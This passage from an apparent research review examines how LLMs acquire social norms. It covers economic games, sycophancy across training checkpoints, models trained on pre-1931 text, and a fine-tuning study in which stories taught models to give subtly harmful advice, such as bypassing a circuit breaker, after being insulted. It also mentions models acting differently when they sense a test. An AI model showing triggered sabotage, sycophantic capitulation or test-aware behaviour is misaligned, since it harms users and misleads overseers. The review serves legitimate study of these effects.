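Every reasoning version gave less than its non-reasoning counterpart, although Claude's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma barely changed. In a ten-round public goods game with four players, groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players, whose contributions they exploited, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

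Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps before making its decision in a one-round public goods game. With 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. Nobody had retrained the model, so neither its corpus nor its post-training can explain the fall. In one example, the steps GPT-4o wrote for itself ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest, so at least some of the reasoning included an instruction to be selfish.

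The effect of reasoning on cooperation seems to depend on the game. In Affonso's mostly ten-round games, reasoning hardly changed how often Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8% without reasoning, 39.3% with it) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5% and 26.5%) cooperated, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek V3. This would make sense if reasoning helps models find the choice that scores highest, since that is defection in a single round but can be cooperation over ten.

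### Offers in bargaining games

In a January 2026 paper, Araujo and Uhlig had six models play the ultimatum game with sums from $10 to $10,000. The average offer was 7.5% of the sum for GPT-5 Mini, 23% for Gemma 3, 33% for a DeepSeek R1 variant, 44% for Llama 3.3 70B, 62% for Mistral 7B and 68% for Llama 3.2 3B. The models' explanations suggest that offers above half may reflect poor strategy more than kindness. Mistral once recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 because this made acceptance more likely, but a proposer who wanted the most money would hardly ever need to offer that much.

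Araujo and Uhlig suspect that post-training has made the models too polite. They didn't test any base models, so this is a guess. GPT-5 Mini was the least generous of the six models even though it has also had post-training, so if post-training is the cause, its effect must depend on its content.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, tested models with publicly available weights in the dictator game. Most offered close to half, even though the recipient couldn't reject the offer. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. The model's role made a large difference. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45% when it was a player but recommended about 1% when it was advising one. Similarly, in the Chicago study, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 90% when it played for itself with another AI but about 20% when it advised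 a person. Commercial agents usually act for someone else, so a model's offers when it plays for itself may be a poor guide to how it negotiates for a client.

Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the Chicago experiment in June with five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Each offered between 30% and 47% on average, close to what people offer. Gu credits post-training with bringing the models closer to human norms. However, the Chicago sample included models with as few as 3 billion parameters, so the extreme offers may have disappeared partly because consumer chatbots are larger and more capable.

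### The values Claude expresses in conversation

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, identified 3,307 values, such as transparency, in Claude's responses to real users. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) sorted these into 339 groups and checked which groups appeared in each of 309,815 conversations. The conversations covered 20 languages and three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7). The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together, after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

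The models differed along four main axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution (being open about uncertainty versus giving a polished, confident answer). Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution and depth, and more often criticised users' work frankly. Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward warmth and deference. The differences were small, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation from the average.

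Claude also differed by language, expressing the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

The language result is more direct evidence about the training data, because the same three models answered in every language. Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that some languages may have a larger share of professional writing. Either explanation could apply to pretraining or post-training data, and Anthropic doesn't yet know which properties of the data cause the differences. Claude may also be adapting appropriately to different conventions of politeness.

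The method provides little evidence of how honest the models are, because a response can express honesty as a value and still be wrong or misleading. The Decoder also points out that the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments, and that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study, assigned the labels.

### Sycophancy from pretraining to the finished assistant

Sycophancy is a more specific failure of honesty, in which a model changes its answer to please a user who has offered no new evidence. Researchers often blame post-training, because people tend to reward agreement. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, October 2026) tested this on 741 checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different points in its training, from 30 open models. Of the checkpoints, 504 were from pretraining.

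Each test starts with a short first-person story. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend because he has a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another, so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then states the opposite opinion, asks something like "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark. Finally, the model gives a second verdict. The main measure is:

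capitulation = P(verdict changes | opposite opinion) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark)

The neutral remark matters because early checkpoints often drop the verdict for no reason. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did so 46% of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage.

Most of the models already capitulated before post-training began. In Olmo 3, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining. K2-Horizon already capitulated at its earliest available checkpoint. In Apertus, capitulation stayed low until fine-tuning on example conversations raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Post-training changed capitulation by a median of 0.11, increasing it in some models and decreasing it in others.

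Two models can give way to pressure equally often but on different stories, so Huang and Cai also studied which of the 240 stories each checkpoint gave way on. They scored how well a checkpoint's pattern predicted the finished model's, beyond what its answers without pressure already predicted, with 1 as a perfect score. Base models had a median score of 0.03. In the six models compared in most detail, the checkpoint after preference training (on pairs of better and worse answers) scored between 0.85 and 0.98.

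Assistants built from the same base also yielded to the opposite opinion on different stories. Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant both started from Llama 3.1 8B. In the peanut cookies story, the opposite opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant. The pattern persisted more when developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without example conversations or preference pairs. For five Olmo models trained this way, the base scored between 0.33 and 0.94.

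A model's level of sycophancy therefore usually appears before post-training, while post-training mostly determines which questions it gives way on. This doesn't show that the models learned to give way from ordinary human conversation, because Olmo's sharp rise coincided with the introduction of instruction data in midtraining, which already resembles an assistant's work. The developers also changed several things at each stage, so the study can't isolate the cause. It is also a limited test of honesty, because half of the planted verdicts are deliberately wrong, and a model that abandons one of those may be correcting a mistake.

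### What the differences imply about the corpus

Several of these results suggest that later training has a large effect on cooperation. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, but R1 gave away 28% in the dictator game and V3 gave away 49%. Cooperation in OpenAI's and Google's small models changed severalfold within a few generations, and the web text they were trained on probably did not change as much.

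Models' moral judgments also vary less than their behavior. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge people who helped or refused to help someone. All but one generally judged it good to help a person with a good reputation and bad to refuse. They disagreed more about helping people with bad reputations. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to the rule that one should refuse to help them. In Affonso's games, however, the same model cooperated 22% of the time after an opponent had defected and only 14% after an opponent had cooperated. A shared corpus could explain why models broadly agree about norms, but it doesn't make each model follow the norms it states.

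Affonso found that the developer predicted a model's cooperation better than model size or generation did, and attributes this mainly to post-training. This inference is weak because each developer chooses both the corpus and the post-training, and nobody outside these companies can check that their corpora are similar. Developers filter the web differently, license different archives and add different synthetic documents. Affonso acknowledges that the data can't establish the cause.

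Even if the corpora were identical, comparing the models would explain only why they differ, not what the corpus contributed to all of them. Two developers could use post-training to select very different characters learned from the same text, and the conduct of both models would still come partly from that text.

Another problem is that the training text describes the games themselves. Economics textbooks explain why a rational player defects, and experimental papers report that people usually share. A model that does either may be recalling what it read about the game rather than reflecting how people in the corpus treat their customers. Cook and colleagues found signs of this. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40% by citing game theory on what people accept. When the researchers rewrote the dictator game as a currency trade with the same best choice, most models became more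 selfish, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. Their written reasoning suggested that the new wording had partly steered them away from the academic literature.

Differences between the two games could also explain that result. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a pot of money to share, while the trader in the rewritten version already owns the currency and has no obvious reason to give a stranger a discount. A fair person might also choose differently in the two cases. Araujo and Uhlig read their models' explanations and concluded that copying from the experimental literature played little or no role. Written explanations are weak evidence either way, since a model can draw on its training data without mentioning it.

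A model may also recognise that it is in a test and choose what looks good. Cook and colleagues cite Salecha and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context implied that someone might judge its answers. Affonso replaced the word "cooperate" with an arbitrary letter, but the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are still easy to recognise. Affonso planned versions with cover stories but didn't run them at scale.

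A better test would have a base model, its finished assistant and checkpoints from each training stage in between play the same games, preferably in an unfamiliar setting. Huang and Cai's study of sycophancy shows that this is feasible for open models. None of the game studies above included this comparison, and outsiders can't make it for Claude, GPT or Gemini because their developers don't release the base models.

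## Models trained on texts from other periods

Models trained only on old texts come closer to a natural experiment on the effect of the corpus, which comparisons between developers can't isolate. They learn the same way modern models do, by predicting the next token, but from text by people with different laws, manners and ideas about what they owed one another. If models take their norms from the corpus, these models should have different norms from modern ones.

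Asking a modern model to write as if it were 1910 is a poor substitute for training one on texts from the period. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) explains that a model prompted this way imitates the period using modern knowledge, and mixes in modern information where its knowledge of the period runs out.

### Building a model of 1930 and a model of 1913

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest historical models, talkie-1930. It has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. All of the text was published before 1931 because works from that period are in the public domain in the United States.

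Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on present-day web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. The two models are the closest thing to a controlled test of how a corpus affects a model. The main confounding factor is text quality, because the software that digitizes old books misreads many scanned pages. In a separate experiment, models trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. The filters also missed some later text, from which talkie learned a few details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

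To turn talkie's base model into a conversation partner, the team first fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from old reference works, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the answers talkie gave to new prompts, and the team trained talkie to make the answers Claude preferred more likely. Finally, the team fine-tuned talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

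In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) set an earlier cut-off and stricter rules. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the tokens came from books in Harvard's libraries. Parliamentary debates supplied 0.36% and trials at London's Old Bailey 0.07%, so little of the training text records what people said to one another.

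Each example answer used in TypewriterLM's post-training could contain only words from a particular pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program discarded any answer that broke this rule. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and human reviewers checked them. The team then trained the historical base model to write questions, which produced another 287,860 examples for a second version of the assistant.

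### Moral verdicts from a 1930 model

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie's moral judgments with those of GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. They took twelve questions from long-running American opinion surveys, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. The topics were:

- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
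- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- sex before marriage, same-sex relations and interracial marriage
- the employment of an openly homosexual teacher
- the death penalty, the physical punishment of children, and police permits for buying guns

The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence. For example, a 1936 Gallup question asked about married women who earn money although their husbands could support them. The researchers rewrote it as a sentence about such a woman taking a job, stopping just before the judgment. They asked the model to complete the sentence with a one-word judgment, then asked separately for a reason. Because a model can answer differently each time, they drew 25 samples per item and prioritized the most common position when choosing a reference answer. GPT-5.5 often avoided taking a side, so they restricted it to two options.

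The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve items. For instance, talkie's output described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful" on the grounds that racial differences were hostile to harmony. On euthanasia and physical punishment, talkie's samples were split.

This is fairly good evidence that a corpus can affect which norms a model states. It is weak evidence of how large the effect is across morality in general, because the researchers chose contested topics and picked the General Social Survey questions from those on which public opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size and post-training, so the modern twin would have been a better comparison. Yakura and colleagues suggest using it in future.

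It is also unclear how closely talkie's verdicts match what people thought in 1930. Its position matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup items. Random guessing would match at least five about 36% of the time. However, the polls date from 1936 to 1969, so some mismatches could reflect changes in opinion after talkie's cut-off.

In the main experiment, Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talk to one of the models and predict its answers to four of the items. Participants guessed whether the model would call each practice good, bad or neither, and why. They had up to three attempts, with feedback after each. Their best attempts averaged 4.27 out of 5 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5.

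Before and after the session, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being "kind, honest, nice, and good". Both groups initially rated people 100 years ago higher. Those who talked to talkie lowered that rating from 5.49 to 4.66, which removed the gap. In the GPT-5.5 group, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

Talkie's answers changed what people believed about honesty in the past, although none of the twelve items was about honesty. Participants mostly asked talkie about women, race and sexuality, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that these topics may have caused part of the change.

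### Prejudice in the Polish models

Post-training complicates any conclusion about talkie's corpus. Kocur (2026) avoided this in *Wieszcz-XIX* by releasing only base models. The three models, with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters, were trained on about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, mostly issues of periodicals.

When Kocur gave the two larger models the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model produced a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model wrote in the tone of a demographic study and invented its statistics, counting 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province three lines later. Because the prompt named the topic, these two samples show only that the models can express the prejudice when prompted on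 the subject.

Kocur therefore also ran the largest model on neutral openings taken from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. Of 2,577 continuations, 320 (12.4%) mentioned such a group anyway. Kocur read 32 of these, in random order, and judged 3 to be prejudiced. If that proportion held for all 320, about 1% of the 2,577 continuations would be prejudiced. Because Kocur read so few, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.4% to 3%.

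Five modern language models checked 301 continuations for prejudice using the same written criterion, and the highest rate was 6.3 times the lowest. Kocur relies only on the hand count. There is no matching count for the Polish periodicals, so the model's rate of prejudice can't be compared with that of its sources.

Spelling shows more precisely how these models imitate. Some Polish printers of the period spelled a common word ending *-cya*, and others spelled it *-cja*. After neutral prompts, the largest model used *-cja* 27% of the time, compared with 33% in a sample of period text that it hadn't trained on. When Kocur first showed it four passages that used only *-cya*, the share of *-cja* fell to 3%, as the mixture account predicts. However, a writer loses nothing by choosing one spelling over the other, so the result may not carry over to honesty.

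### Texts and the people who wrote them

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Each of its 866 questions specifies a setting, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, and nearly all the correct answers come word for word from 187 period texts.

One version of the test measures whether a model assigns the highest probability to the authentic answer or to an alternative that is wrong or out of period. This version includes talkie's modern twin, so it isolates the effect of the corpus better than the comparison with GPT-5.5 does. On questions about missing text, the talkie base model favored the authentic answer 39.5% of the time and the twin 18.2%. The gap was smaller on questions of knowledge and inference (44.0% for talkie and 34.1% for the twin). Part of the difference comes from wording, because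 models trained on modern text tend to assign higher probability to modern phrasing regardless of its content.

When the models had to write their own answers, the order reversed. On tasks such as writing a passage for a given setting, talkie's conversational version scored 32.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where authentic answers average 90. A large model trained mostly on modern text can play a Victorian better than a small model trained almost entirely on text from the period. Modern models still tend to caricature the period, for example by making female characters too pious. The training corpus seems to influence which characters a model plays most easily, but it doesn't prevent a capable model from playing others.

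Underwood and colleagues warn that the written record is a biased sample of past behavior, weighted toward the elite, and that a model of texts may not capture how the people who wrote them thought. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* goes further and argues that these models represent the structure of surviving archives. It distinguishes claims about texts, about the discourse of a period and about its population, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before. By that standard, talkie's answer about interracial marriage is evidence about the books and newspapers it was trained on, and much weaker evidence about what Americans believed in 1930.

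This objection is serious for historians but less so for the idea that models absorb norms from text, because a model that faithfully reproduced a biased archive would still have absorbed what the archive contained. The problem for that idea is that talkie's sources mostly record what people were willing to publish. An editorial against sharp practice in the horse trade would teach a model what people approved of, but not how horse dealers behaved.

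### Modern values in the post-training

A historical model could also pick up modern values after pretraining. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie's behavior less true to its period. An earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after this training, so the AI judge's preferences clearly affected its style. Claude was asked to rate how well talkie followed instructions, not to reward modern opinions, but it could have favored them anyway.

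TypewriterLM's word filter doesn't rule this out either. A sentence such as "A wife should keep her own wages" uses only words that were common in 1913. A modern model also helped choose which answers to keep, and modern text got into the pretraining corpus. Luo and colleagues traced the model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running publication that the library had catalogued by the year of its first issue. They warn that later social values, which are harder to detect than facts, may have leaked in too.

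The moral verdicts could have shown whether talkie kept its 1930 views after training with Claude. But *Time Machine Experiments* describes its historical model as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as having no instruction tuning in another, so it is unclear which version gave the verdicts. Giving the same twelve items to talkie's base and conversational versions would be a simple way to test how much post-training changed its views.

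Even the period material in talkie's post-training may have had a disproportionate effect. It included etiquette manuals, which describe how people ought to behave and were among the first texts that taught talkie how to answer a user. If talkie is courteous, that could come mostly from a small number of manuals rather than from the other 260 billion tokens.

### Honesty and cooperation in trade

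No published study appears to have tested talkie, TypewriterLM or the Polish models for honesty or cooperation in trade or work. Yakura and colleagues leave questions about trust and honesty to later research. The existing evidence covers these models' output on contested moral questions and social groups, which is closer to showing knowledge of a norm than to acting on it.

The economic games that researchers use on modern models might not work well here. Luo and colleagues found that talkie's base model scored 49.8% on a test of everyday common sense, about the same as the 48.8% scored by GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. A model this weak could lose track of a ten-round game, and its choices would then be weak evidence of its willingness to cooperate.

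A more suitable test might be to have talkie and its modern twin finish a letter from a dealer selling a lame horse, and count how often each mentions the lameness. The gap could well be smaller than on the twelve survey items, since people in 1930 also disapproved of cheating customers. A clear gap would be hard to explain, because the two corpora differ in subject matter, formality, genre and scanning errors as well as in how their sellers behave. If talkie mentioned the lameness more often, the reason might be that its training data contained more honest dealers, or only that it contained more formal letters.

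## Training on stories about human characters

Talkie and its modern twin differ in too many ways for researchers to attribute a difference in their honesty to the sellers in their training data. Fine-tuning allows a tighter comparison, because researchers can train copies of one finished model on small sets of text that differ in a single respect. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study from the research group Truthful AI, applies this method to stories about people. The stories contain no AI, so they test whether human conduct affects the behavior of a model that has learned that the assistant is an AI. The paper uses "story imprinting" to mean that an assistant adopts behavior from characters in stories.

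### Building the stories

The stories average 500 to 1,000 words, depending on the dataset, and usually show one person asking another for help. The researchers generated them with language models in two steps. A model first wrote only the dialogue, then added third-person narration around it. This let the researchers change the narration while keeping the dialogue fixed.

The helpers in a set of stories share a distinctive trait. In a simplified example, John asks Alex to comment on a draft without editing it, and Alex starts talking about how bees communicate. The trait is deliberately silly, so that an assistant would have no other reason to show it. If the assistant brings up bees after training, it learned to do so from the stories.

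The researchers turned each story into a training example in which a user asks for a story, without mentioning the trait, and the assistant replies with the full text. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on these examples. They then tested both models in ordinary chat on other subjects, where the assistant gave advice as itself instead of writing fiction about other people. In most tests, another model played the user over several turns and a judge model scored the conversation.

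### Harmful advice after an insult

In the first experiment's sabotage stories, the helper gives good advice until the other character insults them, then stays friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. In the benign stories, nobody is rude and the advice stays good. Both kinds of story cover the same 140 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. The researchers made three training sets of 6,000 stories each, containing 0, 100 or 2,000 sabotage stories.

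The tests used twelve new situations, some with much higher stakes than the stories, such as adjusting an insulin dose. Each fine-tuned model had 720 conversations with a polite user and 720 with a user who insulted it once. After training on a set with 100 sabotage stories (1.7% of the total), GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations with an insult and in none of the polite ones. After training on only benign stories, it did so in 0.9% of the conversations with an insult. In one example, the assistant gave cautious advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. After an insult, it recommended bypassing the breaker.

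Training on more sabotage stories increased sabotage, but less than proportionally. Kimi gave harmful advice after an insult 18.6% of the time with 100 stories and 59.9% with 2,000, so twenty times as many stories roughly tripled the rate. GPT-4.1's rate of severely harmful advice also tripled, from 9.1% to 27.5%. Two amounts aren't enough to establish how the effect grows with the number of stories, but they suggest that filtering out most of the bad examples in a dataset could still leave a substantial part of their effect.

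The 16% figure needs a qualification. An assistant that abandons safe advice after an insult may just be giving in to an annoyed user, which is the sycophancy that Huang and Cai measured. The researchers saw this in some of Kimi's conversations, even when Kimi hadn't trained on any sabotage. They therefore ran a stricter test with fixed messages, in which the user insulted the assistant's writing style and then asked a neutral question with one dangerous option. For example, a parent who had mentioned an eight-month-old son asked whether to stir banana or honey into his oatmeal. (Honey can give infants botulism.)

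On this test, the GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the dangerous option. The one trained on 2,000 did so in 8.4% to 64.4% of attempts after an insult, depending on the question. Kimi's rates were 3.2% to 21.5% with 100 stories and 12.8% to 53.1% with 2,000. The sabotage is therefore well established for the models trained on 2,000 stories. Training on 100 stories clearly changed GPT-4.1, but much of the change may have been a greater readiness to back down.

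### Preferences shown only in body language

In the second experiment, the trait shows only in the narration, which hints at how the helper feels, and never in what the characters say. The helper either works on spreadsheets with someone or comforts them after a loss, and always gives competent advice. In one story, Mai reaches for the keyboard before she has looked away from the colleague asking for help. In another, Reese's fingers stop mid-keystroke. The researchers discarded any story in which either of two judge models found an explicitly named preference.

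The researchers fine-tuned Kimi on 4,000 stories of each kind and asked it which of two tasks it would prefer. The table shows the average probability of choosing the first task in each pair.

| Training stories | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
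| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The tasks in the last column never appeared in the stories, so Kimi had learned something broader than a preference for spreadsheets. Stories about Latin and botany had a similar effect. Kimi chose Latin over botany 81% of the time after stories about helpers who seemed to like Latin, and 22% of the time after the opposite stories. The results for GPT-4.1 are harder to interpret, because the neutral stories alone made it substantially less likely to choose spreadsheets.

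No character in these stories turns down a task, so the assistant can't have copied its choices from them. It learned something closer to a disposition. If the effect extends to honesty, a story about a bookkeeper who files correct accounts but visibly resents doing so might teach the resentment along with the accuracy. The evidence for that is thin, because the researchers recorded only whether Kimi chose A or B. They didn't check whether a model that "dislikes" spreadsheets does worse work on them.

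### Characters who resemble the assistant

A real corpus contains many kinds of people, so the researchers also tested which characters an assistant comes to resemble. They trained Kimi on 8,000 stories, half about a friendly, competent helper and half about a rival type of character. When the other person in the story forbade something, the friendly helper brought up bees and the rival type brought up crows. A second dataset swapped the animals in case one was easier to learn.

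When the rival was dismissive and unhelpful, the assistant adopted the friendly helper's animal in about 50% of conversations and the rival's in about 10%. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that the assistant adopts more from characters who resemble it. The friendly helper also had more influence than a sarcastic but competent helper or a saboteur who sounded like an expert.

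The character's role had a smaller effect. When the rival was a polite person asking for help, the rates were about 30% for the helper and 20% for the help-seeker. The helper also had more influence than a character who worked through the problem as an equal. The pattern held when the researchers made rudeness the trigger and had the characters switch to pirate speech or Shakespearean English. It also held in GPT-4.1, at lower rates.

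The same models also learned from the less influential characters. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) made the models dismissive or sarcastic, the rival's animal became the more common one. A prompt describing a saboteur worked less well and mostly just suppressed the friendly helper's animal. So the persona the models were playing affected which character's habit appeared.

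Another experiment increased the resemblance in steps. The rival was a helpful character who was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. The researchers added these features to the system prompt one at a time. With two features, the rival's animal was more common than the regular helper's, and with all three, the regular helper's animal almost disappeared.

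The affinity effect doesn't seem to depend on post-training. The researchers trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3.1 on the stories as plain text, then used sample dialogues to make it play either a helpful, honest assistant or Fred, an irritable man who would rather be watching TV. The assistant took after the friendly helper in all five pairings. Fred took after the dismissive and sarcastic characters, but he still took after the friendly helper when it was paired with the peer or the help-seeker. This suggests that post-training doesn't decide everything about a model's conduct, but may influence which human characters' habits the model shows by fixing which persona it plays.

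### Characters from elite universities

Stories about sarcastic and friendly helpers differ in almost every line, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. The researchers avoided this problem by varying only the helper's university. They generated stories with a placeholder for the university's name on a mug or sweatshirt, then filled in either an elite university such as Yale or a less prestigious one such as Wichita State. When the other character was confused, helpers from one group of universities brought up otters and helpers from the other group brought up octopuses. The researchers then swapped the university names to make a second dataset of otherwise identical stories.

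GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' animal in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' in 21.7%. The elite helpers had more influence in all six versions of the experiment with GPT-4.1, but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. Kimi showed a large gap (44.7% against 13.0%) at one learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At a rate five times higher, with larger batches, the gap was much smaller (26.5% against 23.3%). The stories also mention the university about five times each, far more often than ordinary writing would.

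The researchers then used the same method on moral opinions, which are closer to norms than the earlier topic of otters. In 6,000 stories, one character argued either for protecting future generations or for prioritizing people alive today. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 favored future generations in its answers to open questions and in its choices between two charities.

| Training stories | Answers favoring the future | Future-focused charity chosen |
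|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters argue for the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters argue for the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

GPT-4.1 moved toward whichever view the elite characters held. But the largest change in the table came from stories that gave both views equal space and assigned universities at random, which raised the choice of the future-focused charity from 16.3% to 69.2%. Training on the debate shifted these choices more than changing who held which opinion. Elsewhere, the researchers saw similar shifts after training on neutral stories, so comparing only with an untrained model would be misleading.

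The researchers suggest that the university effect occurs because the assistant resembles elite graduates in some way, perhaps in having technical expertise in so many subjects. Another explanation is that models trust prestigious sources. However, the researchers cite Slocum and colleagues, who found that the credibility of the people behind a claim made little difference to whether models came to believe it. That study used a different kind of training set, but trust in experts would also not readily explain why a model starts talking about otters.

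### Whether the model is only matching words

A simpler explanation, that the model learned to write "crow" after "don't", could account for some of the talk about animals but not for the other results. The advice about insulin can't repeat wording from a story about travel, and no story contains a statement that someone prefers puzzles to romance novels. An association between words also wouldn't reverse when the assistant becomes sarcastic. When the researchers put the trigger in the user's first message, where it never appeared in the stories, the assistant mentioned animals less often overall but still favored the friendly helper's animal.

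The model may still have relied partly on surface cues. Every insult in the sabotage stories had to include at least one sentence in capital letters, and the insults in the tests had one too, so the model may have responded to the capitals rather than the contempt. In the affinity experiments, the friendly helper's full answers also look more like an assistant's replies than the dismissive character's short deflections do, so similarity of style could explain part of the 50% to 10% gap. It can't explain the university result, because the two sets of stories differed only in the names and the test conversations were about things like barbecues and bathroom tiles.

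The researchers describe the process as pattern matching on the model's internal state instead of on words. They write L_T(x) for that state just after the trigger T appears in a text x, and B for the behavior that follows. Training on the stories teaches the model that L_T(story) leads to B. In a chat, the model produces B if L_T(chat) is similar enough to L_T(story). On this account, the similarity depends a lot on how friendly the character is. It seems to depend less on whether the character is a human or an AI, since stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect in preliminary experiments.

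### The persona selection model

These results may conflict with the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues' theory that post-training selects and refines one of the characters learned in pretraining. In the formal version, Marks and colleagues describe post-training as updating a distribution over hypotheses about the assistant. If h is one of these hypotheses, x the user's message and y the assistant's reply, the update follows Bayes' rule:

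weight of h after training ∝ weight of h before training × P(y | x, h)

Hypotheses that made the reply more likely gain weight. The theory predicts an assistant's behavior by asking what the resulting character would do.

*Story Imprinting* gives two reasons for doubt. The first is that a third-person story isn't direct evidence about the assistant. If a user asks for a story about John and Alex, an honest assistant and a treacherous one might be equally likely to write one in which Alex gives bad advice, so training on that story wouldn't change the weight given to either kind of assistant. Marks and colleagues themselves compare training to raising a child, where praise for bullying teaches a child to bully but praise for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting. Writing about a saboteur seems closer to the school play. The second reason is that the habits are arbitrary, so pretraining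 is unlikely to have supplied a persona with them, such as one who talks about bees whenever someone forbids something.

A defender could reply that the two assistants aren't equally likely to write such a story, because the user asked only for a story and the assistant chose to include the sabotage. If a treacherous assistant were even 5% more likely to write each sabotage story, 100 of them would multiply the odds of treachery by about 130 (1.05 to the power of 100), though the 5,900 benign stories would lower those odds. This reply can't explain the affinity effect, in which the assistant came to resemble the friendly character, because the assistant wrote as many stories about bees as about crows.

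A better defense is that the stories changed how the model predicts friendly, helpful people in general will act, and that the model treats the assistant as one of them. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found that models represent the assistant close to helpful human professionals, and that base models already contain a similar dimension. In the mixture formula from the start of this reference, the stories would change how one type of character acts without changing the weights on the characters. This explanation fits the affinity effect well.

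The essay's view is also compatible with the odd habits. Marks and colleagues say that the assistant needn't be one consistent character and that context can change which version appears, so a model could commit sabotage only after an insult. They also accept that models can learn new things about the assistant, such as how to use a particular software tool.

Accepting this defense makes the theory less about selection. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as refining the assistant roughly within the space of existing personas, but the stories appear to have attached a new habit to a type of person. The theory also needs an account of which personas are close to each other. One commenter on Marks and colleagues' essay proposed measuring how easily training moves a model from one persona to another. The affinity experiments are a way to estimate such distances from behavior.

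Another commenter made a more serious objection, that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Models that learn to write insecure code sometimes become malicious, which Marks and colleagues count as support. The commenter argued that if the models had stayed benign, a supporter could have said that most people who write insecure code are merely careless. One of the three replied that the code in question looked deliberately harmful, and also cited models that began answering as if they lived in the 19th century after learning archaic bird names. If those models had not changed in this way, it would have been hard to count that as support for the theory. The commenter conceded that this example was harder to dismiss.

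The objection also applies to story imprinting. If the stories had left the assistant unchanged, a defender could have pointed to the school play. Comparing human characters with AI characters might be a fairer test, because Marks and colleagues stress that the assistant knows it is an AI and draws on how AIs behave in its training data. This suggests that AI characters should influence the assistant more than human ones do, but the preliminary experiments didn't clearly show that.

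### What this could mean for workplace text

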